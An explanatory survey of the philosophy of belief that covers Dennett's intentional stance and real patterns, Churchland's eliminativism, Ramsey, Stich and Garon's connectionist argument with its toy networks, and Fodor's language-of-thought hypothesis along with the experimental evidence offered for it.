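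Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a broker order 500 shares in General Motors and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have placed the order with different movements, or somebody else could have placed it, and the market would have reacted in much the same way. Unless the Martians see what all these possible events have in common, they don't understand the market.

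Dennett also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human both predict how Mrs Gardner's evening will go. The Martian has to work out, among much else, that a car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human has only heard one side of a phone call, so her success looks like magic to the Martian. Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets against a human is already treating her as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. He concludes that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and those they communicate with.

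Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, asks what the Martians could be missing if they can predict every movement. They could even find out what would have happened if the broker had sent a letter, by rerunning the calculation from a different starting point. But they would have to do this separately for every case, and they couldn't learn from any single calculation why so many different starting points lead to the same result. One short description covers all the cases, which is enough to pass the compression test even if no Martian uses it.

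Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, makes a similar point with machines. Pressing one button on a box makes a red light flash on another box, and pressing a second button makes a green one flash. Scientists find an ordinary computer in each box and can trace every step from button to light, but they can't explain why each button always produces the same color. It does so because one button sends a statement the first computer counts as true, the other sends a statement it counts as false, and the second computer checks each statement against its own store of facts.

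Churchland has a different worry. He thinks philosophers protect folk psychology with a trick that could also have protected alchemy. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt, and they could predict and control some of what metals do. A defender could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being disposed to shine, melt and combine in certain ways, so that alchemy was correct whatever atoms turned out to be like.

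The alchemists' defender would be partly right by the compression test. Shininess and a tendency to melt do go together, and chemists still talk about metals. But the alchemists added false assumptions, such as that they could make gold by combining the right spirits. So it matters which assumptions folk psychology's predictions depend on. People who expect Anna to stop at the shop don't rely on the assumption that her belief is a separate item in her brain, so their predictions could still work if that assumption turned out to be false.

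### Two ways to make a bar code

Dennett printed his second set of frames to show that a pattern in behaviour need not come from a matching pattern in the brain, as Fodor thought it must. For the first set, his program started from perfect squares and added noise. For the second, it scattered black dots around five evenly spaced positions, following a bell curve at each, which produced dark and light bands without edges. The program then repeatedly picked three dots at random, one above another, and gave all three the majority colour. After many repetitions the bands have fairly sharp edges, although no instruction specifies where an edge should go.

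The voting works because dots in the same column are equally far from the centre of a band. If a share p of the dots in a column is black, and each dot is independent of the others, the chance that at least two out of three are black is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

A column that is mostly black therefore becomes blacker, and one that is mostly white becomes whiter:

| Share of black dots at the start | After one round of voting | After two | After three |
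|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 28% | 20% |

After the first round, the dots are no longer quite independent, so the later figures are approximate. An edge forms roughly where the share of black dots crosses 50%.

Dennett concedes that someone who looks closely can tell the two sets apart. In the first set, the edges almost always fall exactly on dots 10, 20, 30 and so on, whereas in the second they are more often a dot or so out of place. He could have tuned the program to make this rarer, but he says the difference doesn't affect his point. Even when the evidence strongly favours one process over the other, it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both sets as bar code.

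The concession does not undermine premise 3, since "bar code" shortens the description of both sets. But if the two processes leave different traces, an observer with enough data can do better than "bar code" by describing where the edges tend to slip, just as Brown did better than Jones by finding order in the noise. So how behaviour departs from the simple pattern may be evidence about what is inside, and Dennett can't treat all of it as noise.

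In Anna's case, the evidence would come from her lapses. Suppose she tells a guest there is milk but buys a pint on the way home. If her belief is a discrete item that other processes sometimes interfere with, such lapses might be scattered at random. If there is no sharp fact about what she believes, they should cluster in borderline cases and depend on how the question comes up. The test would not be decisive, because someone who thinks beliefs are discrete could explain this pattern by saying that Anna is only 80% sure about the milk. Still, it suggests that the dispute is partly about evidence, not just about which description is more convenient.

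Premise 3 also applies only to patterns, not to everything we recognise by its pattern. A forgery may match a person's signature exactly, but it isn't their signature because someone else wrote it. If beliefs are like signatures, the process that produces the behaviour matters, and premise 4 is false.

### An order that nobody wrote down

Dennett still has to explain how a process could produce something as orderly as reasoning without containing the same order. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's discussion of Aristotle's practical syllogism, a form of reasoning that leads from something a person wants, and a fact about how to get it, to an action. As Dennett quotes her, Anscombe thought it would usually be absurd to take the syllogism as a description of actual mental processes. She valued it because it describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done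 with intentions". For example, if Anna wants tea with milk, thinks the milk is in the fridge and opens the fridge, her action fits the syllogism whether or not she went through its steps.

Dennett thinks philosophers have mostly considered two kinds of regularity. Planets follow the laws of physics because they can't do otherwise, and some systems follow rules by consulting them, as a cook does with a recipe. He places a third kind between these, regularities that survive because they are good design. Nothing in a bird states the principles of aerodynamics, but its wings conform to them because birds with badly shaped wings left fewer descendants. Similarly, a brain might come to follow a wise rule of thought, such as not acting on two beliefs that contradict each other, because evolution and learning eliminated the alternatives.

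This explains why people are roughly rational in general, but it explains particular beliefs less well. Wings took millions of years to evolve, whereas Anna learned about the milk this morning, when she put it in the fridge. Something in her must have changed then, and that change must still affect what she does tonight. The change could be spread over many connections that also serve other beliefs, so the objection doesn't require discrete vehicles. But it does favour a distributed encoding over the idea that nothing inside her carries the content.

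Dennett admitted in *True Believers* that the appeal to evolution is true but "strikingly uninformative", because it doesn't explain how the machinery works. In 1981 he expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct. He reasoned that every small addition to what a system can perceive or do tends to multiply its internal complexity. The brain copes with this somehow, and human language was the only known compact system that could represent almost anything. He thought it was beyond serious doubt that behaviour contains the pattern that belief ascriptions describe, but he left open whether a similar pattern in the brain produces it. He found the evidence for that suggestive but not overwhelming.

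### The program that wanted its queen out

Dennett's "A Cure for the Common Code?", a critical discussion of Fodor reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), describes a chess program that gets its queen out early, although its code contains no instruction to do so. A programmer told Dennett that this program, written by a rival, "thinks it should get its queen out early". That description is useful because an opponent can count on chasing the queen around the board.

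A chess program could have a habit of bringing its queen out early if it searches only a few moves ahead and scores each position partly by how many squares its pieces attack. A queen in the middle of an empty board attacks 27 squares, far more than any other piece, so bringing it out raises the score quickly. If the program doesn't search far enough ahead to detect how much time it will lose when the opponent attacks the queen, it will keep making the same mistake. The habit then comes from the scoring rule and the short search together. A programmer could get rid of it by giving less weight to attacked squares, but that would also change how the program uses its bishops and rooks.

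The example shows that a belief ascription can be accurate and useful even if no inner state has the same content, but not that all of a system's beliefs could be like this. The same program stores the position of every piece explicitly, and it could not play without doing so. Its supposed belief about the queen is also more like a habit than like Anna's belief about the milk. If Anna learns that the milk has gone off, she will change her plans for tea, breakfast and shopping. The program can't combine its preference for early queen moves with the information that this opponent is good at punishing them.

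Dennett uses nearly the same words about a person in *Real Patterns*, where one belief an observer might ascribe is "She thinks she should get her queen out early". A human player might well have this habit without ever putting it into words. But she could also have learned it as a rule from a bad chess book, and an observer might not be able to tell which from her games alone.

### Belief reports as measurements

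A sentence could describe Anna's belief well even if there is no such sentence in her head. Churchland points out that physicists use numbers in a similar way when they say that an object has a mass of 5 kilograms, although there is no number five inside it. The number is useful because relations between numbers match relations between physical quantities. For example, dividing the force on an object by its mass gives its acceleration. In "Anna believes that p", the sentence p plays the same role as the number. The sentences p and "if p then q" together imply q, and someone who believes both will normally believe q as well. We can therefore use logical relations between sentences to work out what people will think and do, without assuming that they have the sentences in their heads.

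Churchland made this comparison to show that folk psychology is a theory, and so might be false. His image of a sentence as a projection comes later in the same paper, in the first of three scenarios in which neuroscience replaces folk psychology. He asks readers to excuse the scenarios' lack of substance. In the first, the brain's language areas act as a lens that flattens part of a many-dimensional state into a one-dimensional string of words. Dennett slightly shortens Churchland's phrase, "true kinematical state".

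A projection always loses information. If a state consists of two numbers and the projection adds them, the states (3, 1) and (1, 3) both become 4. Anna's sentence "There's milk in the fridge" likewise leaves out how sure she is, how much milk she remembers and how annoyed she would be to find it gone. Churchland estimates that spoken English carries fewer than 500 bits a second, while the nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain could carry more than 200 million.

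Churchland and Dennett draw opposite conclusions from this image. Churchland admits that the projections carry significant information about the underlying state, but he thinks a theory built on them must misdescribe that state because they capture so little of it. Dennett thinks belief talk only needs to capture enough to predict behaviour. They agree about how projection works but disagree about whether a description must match the underlying laws to be about something real. The compression test favours Dennett here, since a pattern can be real and still leave out most of the data.

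Engel objects that measurement needs a regular link between the instrument and what it measures. A telephone, for example, turns an electric current into sound according to a law, and without that law the sound would carry no message. If belief reports measure states of the brain, there must be regular correlations between the reports and those states. Engel thinks this pushes Dennett towards either Fodor, who expects symbols in the brain to match our beliefs, or Churchland, who expects neuroscience to make belief talk unnecessary.

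A third option is a regular link that doesn't connect each report with its own part of the brain. A thermometer's reading depends on the average energy of a vast number of molecules, though no single molecule has a temperature. A distributed encoding would allow belief reports to depend on the brain in a similarly regular way. But Engel is right that there has to be some such link, and that Dennett doesn't describe it. The computer scientist John McCarthy had already asked for such a description in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He wanted more analysis of how beliefs are physically represented and why people can often do without knowing the details, though he added that most of this analysis would be compatible with the ancient Greek belief that people think with their livers.

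### Belief and opinion

Dennett thinks language explains why beliefs seem so distinct from one another, even if what lies behind belief talk is diffuse. People can't say what they want without choosing some words rather than others, so they often have to be more specific than their desires were. Someone who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy may have been ready to settle for much less, but having said it, she now wants exactly that. The same thing happens when people put their convictions into words. Words are discrete, so they sharpen a blurred state much as voting sharpened the blurred bands.

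Dennett therefore distinguishes beliefs from opinions. An opinion, in his sense, is roughly a bet on the truth of a particular sentence, so only creatures with language can have opinions. Beliefs guide behaviour whether or not anyone has put them into words. The Greek philosopher Democritus may have held an entirely false theory of physics, but this would have made little difference to his many ordinary beliefs about things like which house he lived in and what to look for in a good pair of sandals.

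This helps explain why philosophers find it natural to think of beliefs as sentences in the head, since nearly all their examples are things people would say. But it also limits Dennett's conclusion, because a person can bet on a sentence only if she has stored it or can reconstruct it. A discrete vehicle is therefore more plausible for an opinion than for other beliefs. Someone who has memorised that Canberra is the capital of Australia may have something close to that sentence in her head. The case against discrete vehicles is stronger for beliefs that nobody has put into words, including those of animals and infants.

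### How far the argument goes

Dennett's discussion of patterns is not enough to support premise 4, because printed dots can form a pattern without having beliefs. He defends the premise in *True Believers* by arguing that passing his test requires more of a system's insides than it appears to. A simple thermostat could just as well control the level of water in a tank, so its states are hardly about heat. Suppose that engineers give it eyes, ears and some knowledge of geography, and let it buy its own fuel. Its inner workings must then become far more complicated, and there are fewer other jobs it could do without changes. By the time it is as versatile as a person, it is reasonable to say that its organisation represents the world. Dennett therefore allows for inner representations, but he thinks that we should first establish that the intentional strategy works on a system, and only then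 interpret some of its inner states as representations.

People can also be tempted to take the intentional stance where it adds very little. Beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, describes an experiment in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed snake-like chains that swam around, picked up loose spheres and grew faster as they did so. Viewers found it hard not to see the chains as hungry predators, even though physicists fully understand how they move. Beim Graben concludes that knowing the physics doesn't stop anyone from taking the intentional stance. But we can predict nearly as much by saying that a chain picks up the spheres it meets as by calling it hungry. Premise 4 is more plausible for people, because attributing beliefs to them supports far more predictions than any similarly simple description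 of their behavior could.

Dennett claims that Fodor and Churchland have both gone well beyond the evidence, not that he has refuted them, and he says only that his own view is quite possibly right. The blurred frames show that a process without edges can produce something very like bar code. Finding out whether the brain produces behaviour in a similar way would require studying brains.

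## The argument from neural networks against belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that the brain might turn out to work in a way that leaves no room for beliefs. They were writing about connectionism, the approach that explains thinking with neural networks, and in particular about networks that store everything they know in the same set of connections. Their argument has three premises:

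1. Folk psychology assumes propositional modularity.
2. Networks of this kind violate propositional modularity.
3. If the best account of human memory violates propositional modularity, there are no beliefs.

So if networks of this kind give the best account of human memory, nobody believes anything.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional conclusion. They thought it was too early to tell whether human memory works like such a network. They also pointed out that someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the argument to show instead that these networks are bad models of memory. They expected critics of connectionism such as Fodor to welcome the argument for that reason.

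Propositional modularity is the thesis that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause other beliefs and behaviour. Ramsey and colleagues illustrate how folk psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete with the story of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Most people find this story easy to accept. Beliefs also have the effects they do because of what they mean. Someone who thinks that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then hears that it has snowed, will usually expect the train to be late. When a person has two reasons for going to the office, it seems to make sense to ask which one she acted on.

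Older models of memory fit this picture well. In the semantic networks that psychologists designed around 1970, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting one of these nodes leaves the rest of the memory unchanged.

### Networks A and B

The argument applies only to networks that meet three conditions. They spread information widely over their weights. Their individual hidden units, which lie between input and output, don't stand for anything recognisable. And their designers offer them as accounts of thinking itself, rather than of the machinery that thinking runs on. Networks that meet the second condition are "subsymbolic", Smolensky's term in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) for networks whose features are finer than the concepts people consciously think with. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary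 on Smolensky's paper, Stich had already suggested that such models would threaten folk psychology if they succeeded.

Ramsey and colleagues built a small example, Network A, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It receives each sentence as a string of sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property attributed to it. For example, "Dogs" is 11000011 and "have fur" is 00001111. Each hidden unit and the output unit adds a number, called a bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs. With 64 weights into the hidden units, 4 into the output unit and 5 biases, the network has 73 adjustable numbers.

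Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained their network on ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

The network needs its hidden units to score these sentences correctly. If the inputs fed the output unit directly, the score for each sentence would be a number for the animal plus a number for the predicate. The number for dogs would have to be higher than the number for fish for "Dogs have legs" to score above "Fish have legs", but lower for "Fish have fins" to score above "Dogs have fins", which is impossible. The network therefore can't store information about dogs separately from information about legs.

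Three animals and seven predicates make 21 possible sentences, which leaves five that the network was not trained on. Ramsey and colleagues report its answers to two of them. It correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales". Random guessing would get both right one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that the network generalises. Still, the codes for the three animals differ equally from one another, so if the network treats cats more like dogs than like fish, it learned to do so from the training sentences.

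Ramsey and colleagues gave Network B the same design as Network A and trained it on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differ from Network A's throughout, and no particular difference corresponds to the extra sentence.

First, neither network has a part that stores one particular proposition. Each answer depends on many weights, and those weights also affect the answers to many other sentences. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur played a part in a particular answer.

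Ramsey and colleagues' second conclusion is that networks trained to accept the same sentence would share no projectible feature that connectionist theory could describe. Folk psychology treats "believes that dogs have fur" as projectible, so it should generalise from one believer to the next. But one could train countless networks to accept "Dogs have fur" by adding or removing a few other sentences, and Ramsey and colleagues argue that, in connectionist theory, these networks would be just a list of unrelated cases.

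The comparison between A and B supports these conclusions less well than it seems. Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sentences would usually have different weights throughout as well. Network A's hidden units, along with their connections, can also be arranged in 24 ways, each with a different list of weights but identical behavior. A better experiment would be to teach "Fish have eggs" to the finished Network A and check which of its other answers changed.

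### Can shared weights store separate beliefs?

Some critics, including Dennett, doubted that anyone could train such a network on thousands of sentences instead of sixteen. Others objected that Henry can learn where the keys are by being told once, whereas Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues replied that their thesis is conditional, so Ramsey and colleagues "win by default" if these networks are bad models of memory. But in that case, their argument has no bearing on whether people have beliefs. Researchers have since resolved the doubt about scale by training far larger networks, and can now test directly whether changing one fact in them disturbs others.

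Three further objections concern premise 2. The first is that Network A might store its sentences separately in some way that is hard to see. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument. They think it is up to their critics to show that it is likely.

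Other critics proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that sentence. In Network A the four activations are 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a network has only one such pattern at a time, and only while it is processing the sentence, whereas people keep their beliefs even when asleep.

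This suggests identifying the belief with a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, much as sugar is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but deny that they are separate. They all depend on the same weights, so it is hard to see how one could contribute to an inference while another did not.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, attack the assumption behind this reply that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes their counterexample as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though its encoding is distributed.

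A toy network with four input units connected directly to one output unit shows how this is possible. A positive output means "true", a negative one "false", and zero means that the network has no opinion. Three sentences have the codes P = (1, 1, 1, 1), Q = (1, −1, 1, −1) and R = (1, 1, −1, −1). At first the network accepts P, rejects Q and knows nothing about R. To teach it R, one adds a quarter of R's code to the weights:

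| | Weights | Output for P | Output for Q | Output for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning R | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After learning R | 0.25, 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

All four weights have changed, but the answers to P and Q are the same as before. Subtracting these changes removes R and nothing else, just as Henry forgot only about the keys. When the network computes its answer to P, the changes that encode R contribute 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. R therefore has no effect on that answer, although the network uses every weight that encodes R.

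This works because the three codes are at right angles, but a network with four input units can have at most four such codes. When codes overlap, learning one sentence somewhat disturbs the others. Defenders of the 1990 argument have also objected that no feature of Forster and Saidel's network is really both distributed and separable. In the toy network, however, the same four weights store all three sentences, and each can be added or removed separately.

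So a belief can have a discrete vehicle, meaning one that can be added or removed by itself, even if it shares every physical element with other beliefs. A system can fit possibilities (a) and (b) at once. Nobody has shown that Network A is like this, but Ramsey and colleagues can't rule it out just because its sentences share weights.

### What the networks have in common

Premise 2 also depends on the claim that networks storing the same belief have nothing relevant in common. Clark (1990) replied in *Connectionist minds* that they may share structure at a higher level, which researchers can find by cluster analysis. They give a network each of its inputs, record the activations of the hidden units, and group inputs that produce similar activations into a tree. "Dogs have fur" might sit close to "Cats have fur" and far from "Fish have fins". Two networks with very different weights can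 have the same tree. For example, swapping the hidden units around changes the list of weights but not the distances between activation patterns.

Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, thought cluster analysis had seemed to offer an important link between symbols and networks, but came to doubt this because of other researchers' work on the statistics of language. One reason for caution is that the clusters may simply mirror the training data. The sixteen sentences already group dogs with cats, so anyone could produce much the same tree without a network. To show that the clusters affect the network's answers, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the answers changed accordingly.

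In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a later book by Clark, Stich (1994) also objects that Clark does not explain when activations, which change gradually during training, begin to represent something, or how they could misrepresent it. The first problem is not very serious for beliefs, because people can also come to believe something gradually. The second is more serious, because a pattern that represents whatever produces it can never be wrong.

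Smolensky also replied to the 1990 paper, looking for the missing projectible predicates within connectionist theory itself. The toy network shows that this can work in a simple case. Whatever else such a network has learned, it accepts R if and only if w₁ + w₂ − w₃ − w₄ is greater than zero, where w₁ to w₄ are its weights. All networks of this design that accept R therefore share a feature that connectionist theory can describe. For Network A, the condition for accepting "Dogs have fur" involves 41 of the 73 numbers, because the weights from input units set to zero make no difference. Checking that condition amounts to running the network on the sentence, and a network with different input codes would have to meet a different condition.

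Dennett can say that the shared feature lies in behaviour, as it does for spring-driven and battery-powered alarm clocks. In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark argues more generally that a good higher-level description can group together physically different mechanisms. He thinks the concepts of folk psychology may do this even if they don't pick out discrete states.

Ramsey and colleagues would answer that they intend their networks to describe thinking at the same level as folk psychology. If so, the two descriptions compete, and we should accept the one with more accurate categories. But this answer relies heavily on their third condition. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, a description of weights and units belongs to a lower level, and we have no reason to expect beliefs to appear in it. *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* questions whether such descriptions belong to the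 level of thinking, because the units and connections of a typical network don't correspond to anything known to exist in the kind of thinking it models.

Network A does not count as a believer even if we judge belief by behaviour. Saying that it "believes that dogs have fur" lets us predict one output and little else, and its sixteen trained answers can be listed in only sixteen bits. Someone who believes that dogs have fur will expect hair on the sofa, warn an allergic guest, and be surprised by a bald dog. If a much larger network of the same kind did all this, it would share a rich pattern with people who have the belief, whatever its weights were.

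### What folk psychology assumes

Egan accepts that folk psychology assumes something like propositional modularity. She also accepts that beliefs are inner causes, which Dennett's defenders often deny. But she thinks folk psychology makes no claim about how the brain realises these causes. Ramsey and colleagues infer that a proposition can't play a causal role in what the network does unless some part of the network represents it alone. Egan argues that to support this inference, they would have to show that distributed representations have no effects, which they never try to do.

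Her main example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which she thinks has a distinct role in genetics although the chemical structure behind it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. This is a poor example because a change to a single letter of DNA causes sickle-cell anaemia. The word processor is a better example, because a sentence can be a single item for the person who deletes it while the hardware stores it in scattered pieces.

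Egan argues that ordinary people have no view about how brains store beliefs, citing psychologists' finding that children can use the concepts of belief and desire competently by about six or seven. Children of this age show no sign of having opinions about how beliefs are stored. Adults who agree about what someone believes may also disagree completely about what beliefs are made of. This evidence is limited, because a practice can depend on an assumption that its followers have never considered. But everyday predictions, like those about Anna and the milk, don't seem to depend on an assumption about how brains store beliefs.

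Egan thinks scientists could still discover that someone has no beliefs. If Martians moved a person's limbs and mouth by remote control, her behaviour might fit folk psychology perfectly, but her own beliefs would not be causing it. The philosopher Radu Bogdan rejects premise 1 more completely. He thinks folk psychology is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, not an early theory of how minds work.

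Egan also answers a related argument by the philosopher Martin Davies. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that each is unmarried. Davies thinks that, according to common sense, both inferences come from one inner state, the person's grasp of the concept "bachelor". Distributed networks often have no such common state. In Smolensky's example, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar are similar but share no identical part. Egan replies that common sense implies only that the thinker has one ability, and that whether one state or many produce it is a question for scientists.

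### From a false theory to no beliefs

According to premise 3, people have no beliefs if folk psychology is wrong about modularity. But theories are often wrong about things that exist. Ancient astronomers had false ideas about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that there were no planets. In contrast, chemists and physicists concluded that caloric, the fluid supposed to carry heat, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no general rule for telling these two kinds of case apart. They rely on how different the old and new entities seem, which they describe as a judgement call.

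A year later one of them, Stich, changed his mind. In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), he argued that even if folk psychology makes many false claims about beliefs, concluding that there are no beliefs requires a theory of reference, an account of what makes a word stand for something. On one theory, "belief" refers to whatever fits nearly everything folk psychology says about beliefs. A few mistakes in folk psychology would then mean that beliefs don't exist. But by the same standard, almost nothing else that scientists talk about would exist either, since every theory probably contains some mistakes.

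On a rival theory, a word refers to whatever has the right historical connection to its use. The philosopher William Lycan therefore expected "belief" to refer to some kind of inner state that carries information, even if common sense is wrong about most of its properties. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon replied in 1990 that by Lycan's reasoning phlogiston would also exist, and would be oxygen. Stich later withdrew this reply. He had come to think that when a theory turns out to be badly wrong, there is often no fact about whether its words refer to anything.

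Stich suggests testing this by imagining that scientists reject the claims of a theory we accept, one after another, and asking at each step whether its central term still refers to anything. He found that most people who try this eventually have no clear opinion. He admits that he had no systematic data, but his doubt doesn't depend entirely on the test. He argues that even if our intuitions did give an answer, they reflect only one of many possible ways to connect words with things, and it is unclear why anyone should care about that one.

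Stich's doubts weaken premise 3, but premise 1, in the form the argument needs, is the weakest of the three. "Functionally discrete" could mean that a person can lose one belief, or act on it, without losing or acting on the others, however her brain stores them. The story about Henry suggests that folk psychology assumes this much, but the toy network meets this condition with shared weights, so sharing weights doesn't establish premise 2. The phrase could also mean that each belief has its own identifiable part of the brain. Network A lacks such parts, but neither Henry's lapse nor the case of a person with two reasons for going to the office suggests that ordinary people expect them. The hardest thing for a distributed network is still to act on one belief while another stays idle, because in most networks the codes overlap and the idle belief's contribution won't cancel out exactly.

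## Arguments that belief requires the right kind of inner state

The argument from neural networks depends on what folk psychology assumes about beliefs, but two other kinds of argument do not. Fodor and his followers argue that structured inner representations best explain how people think and behave. Other philosophers argue that a system could behave exactly like a believer and still believe nothing if the wrong process produced its behaviour.

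### Fodor's case for a language of thought

Fodor agreed with Dennett that folk psychology predicts behaviour well, and thought it does so because it roughly describes what goes on in the brain. On his view, Anna has a sentence in an inner code that means there is milk in the fridge, and another that expresses her wish for tea with milk. Her brain combines them by steps that follow their logical form, and she goes to the fridge. Predictions sometimes fail because tiredness or distraction interferes with these steps. Behaviour would then be like Dennett's first set of frames, in which his program drew perfect squares and added noise.

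Dennett used his second set to show that a process without perfect squares can produce much the same result. Fodor therefore needed independent evidence for the clean process, which he found in the productivity and systematicity of thought.

Thought is productive, meaning that people can form an unlimited number of new thoughts. Someone with inner symbols for 100 people and 20 relations, such as loving or employing, can form 100 × 20 × 100 = 200,000 thoughts about who stands in which relation to whom. Adding "Carol thinks that", or the same phrase with any of the other names, to the start of each thought gives another 20 million, and the thinker can repeat this step for as long as memory allows. No brain could store all these thoughts separately, but a brain could build them from a small stock of reusable symbols.

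Thought is also systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain others. Whoever can think that Ann loves Bob can think that Bob loves Ann. This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in a different order. By contrast, a tourist who has memorised sentences from a phrasebook may be able to ask where the station is without being able to say anything else about stations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, add that whoever can believe something can also doubt it, hope for it or deny it. They explain this by saying that all these attitudes use the same representation in different ways.

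Fodor regarded it as a contingent fact about human beings that anyone who can think "Ann loves Bob" can also think "Bob loves Ann." *Explainability Through Systematicity* distinguishes systematicity in thinking from systematicity in what people think, since the two propositions are related however anyone manages to think them. Dennett could use this distinction, because we would hardly say that a child thinks Ann loves Bob if she had no idea what it would be for Bob to love Ann. Part of the symmetry may therefore come from our standards for ascribing thoughts. We would still need to explain how a brain meets those standards, and reusable symbols are one good explanation.

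Systematicity also concerns which thoughts people can have, not how they store the ones they believe. Maps are systematic in much the same way, but a map doesn't store each fact separately. Anyone who can draw the church north of the pub can also draw the pub north of the church.

### Recent evidence for a language of thought

Partly for this reason, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, mostly set productivity and systematicity aside. Fodor's supporters used to call the language of thought the only game in town. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim that it is merely the best, and identify it by six properties:

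- It has discrete constituents. Deleting "square" from "pink square object" leaves the other words as they were, but nobody can rub out the shape in a picture of a pink square and leave the colour.
- Its symbols stay the same in different roles, so "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It applies predicates to things, as in "Mary is tall", to make something true or false.
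- It has logical symbols such as "not", "or" and "if".
- The mind can draw inferences from it automatically, without using a natural language.
- Its symbols can be abstract, so that one can stand for bottles without giving them a shape or colour.

A code doesn't need all six properties to count as a language of thought, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that they tend to occur together. They report finding the properties in computer models of learning, in how people perceive objects, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in people's quick, intuitive judgements. They chose these areas for seeming least like language, which makes the evidence more impressive.

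The second property is meant to exclude some neural networks. Smolensky had proposed that a network could represent "John loves Mary" by multiplying each number in its pattern for John by each number in its pattern for the role of lover, doing the same for Mary and the role of loved one, and adding the two results. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that this imitates a sentence without preserving the original elements. The pattern for John does not appear in the sum, but if the patterns for the two roles are at right angles, a simple calculation with the pattern for "lover" recovers it. Such a network would have a distributed encoding, even if it had no language of thought.

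In *Neither Neural Networks nor the Language-of-Thought Alone Make a Complete Game*, a commentary published with the paper, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2023) accept that language-like representations are part of the best account, but think nobody can understand them apart from the other parts. Phillips (2024), in *A category theory perspective on the Language of Thought*, similarly complains that the language-of-thought hypothesis assumes a connection between symbols and other formats without explaining it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues already grant that minds also use images, maps and structures like neural networks. This makes their position more plausible, but it also means that evidence of inner symbols in, say, vision doesn't show that Anna's belief about the milk consists of such symbols.

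### Experiments on belief

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that dispositionalists can't explain what psychologists have found about belief. In an experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956, people who had to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts, although these are the same cards. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the second group's belief about the task contained two negations, so they had to translate each spade into "not a diamond and not a heart" before they could sort it. A dispositionalist who says that the second group was disposed to sort more slowly restates the result without explaining it.

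In another experiment, from 2012, people read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The researchers then flashed a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice, and this made people quicker to respond to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind automatically draws inferences from the logical form of what it represents. But a one-way link from 3 to 8 would have the same effect. Still, people formed the link after reading a sentence, so something in them must be able to turn "if" sentences into links that run in the right direction.

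Both results concern sentences that people had just read or heard. Dennett would expect something sentence-like in such cases, since they involve what he calls opinions. The results are weaker evidence about beliefs that nobody has put into words.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite semantic priming, one of the most reliable effects in psychology. After reading "doctor", people recognise "nurse" as a word faster than "tree". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by links between stored representations. But a network in which the patterns for "doctor" and "nurse" overlapped would presumably show priming too, because reading "doctor" would already have activated part of the pattern for "nurse".

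Their most surprising evidence concerns how beliefs change. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do an extremely boring task, turning knobs, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those paid $1 later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who lied for $1 had to face having done something bad for almost nothing. This clashed with their belief that they were good people, and they relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

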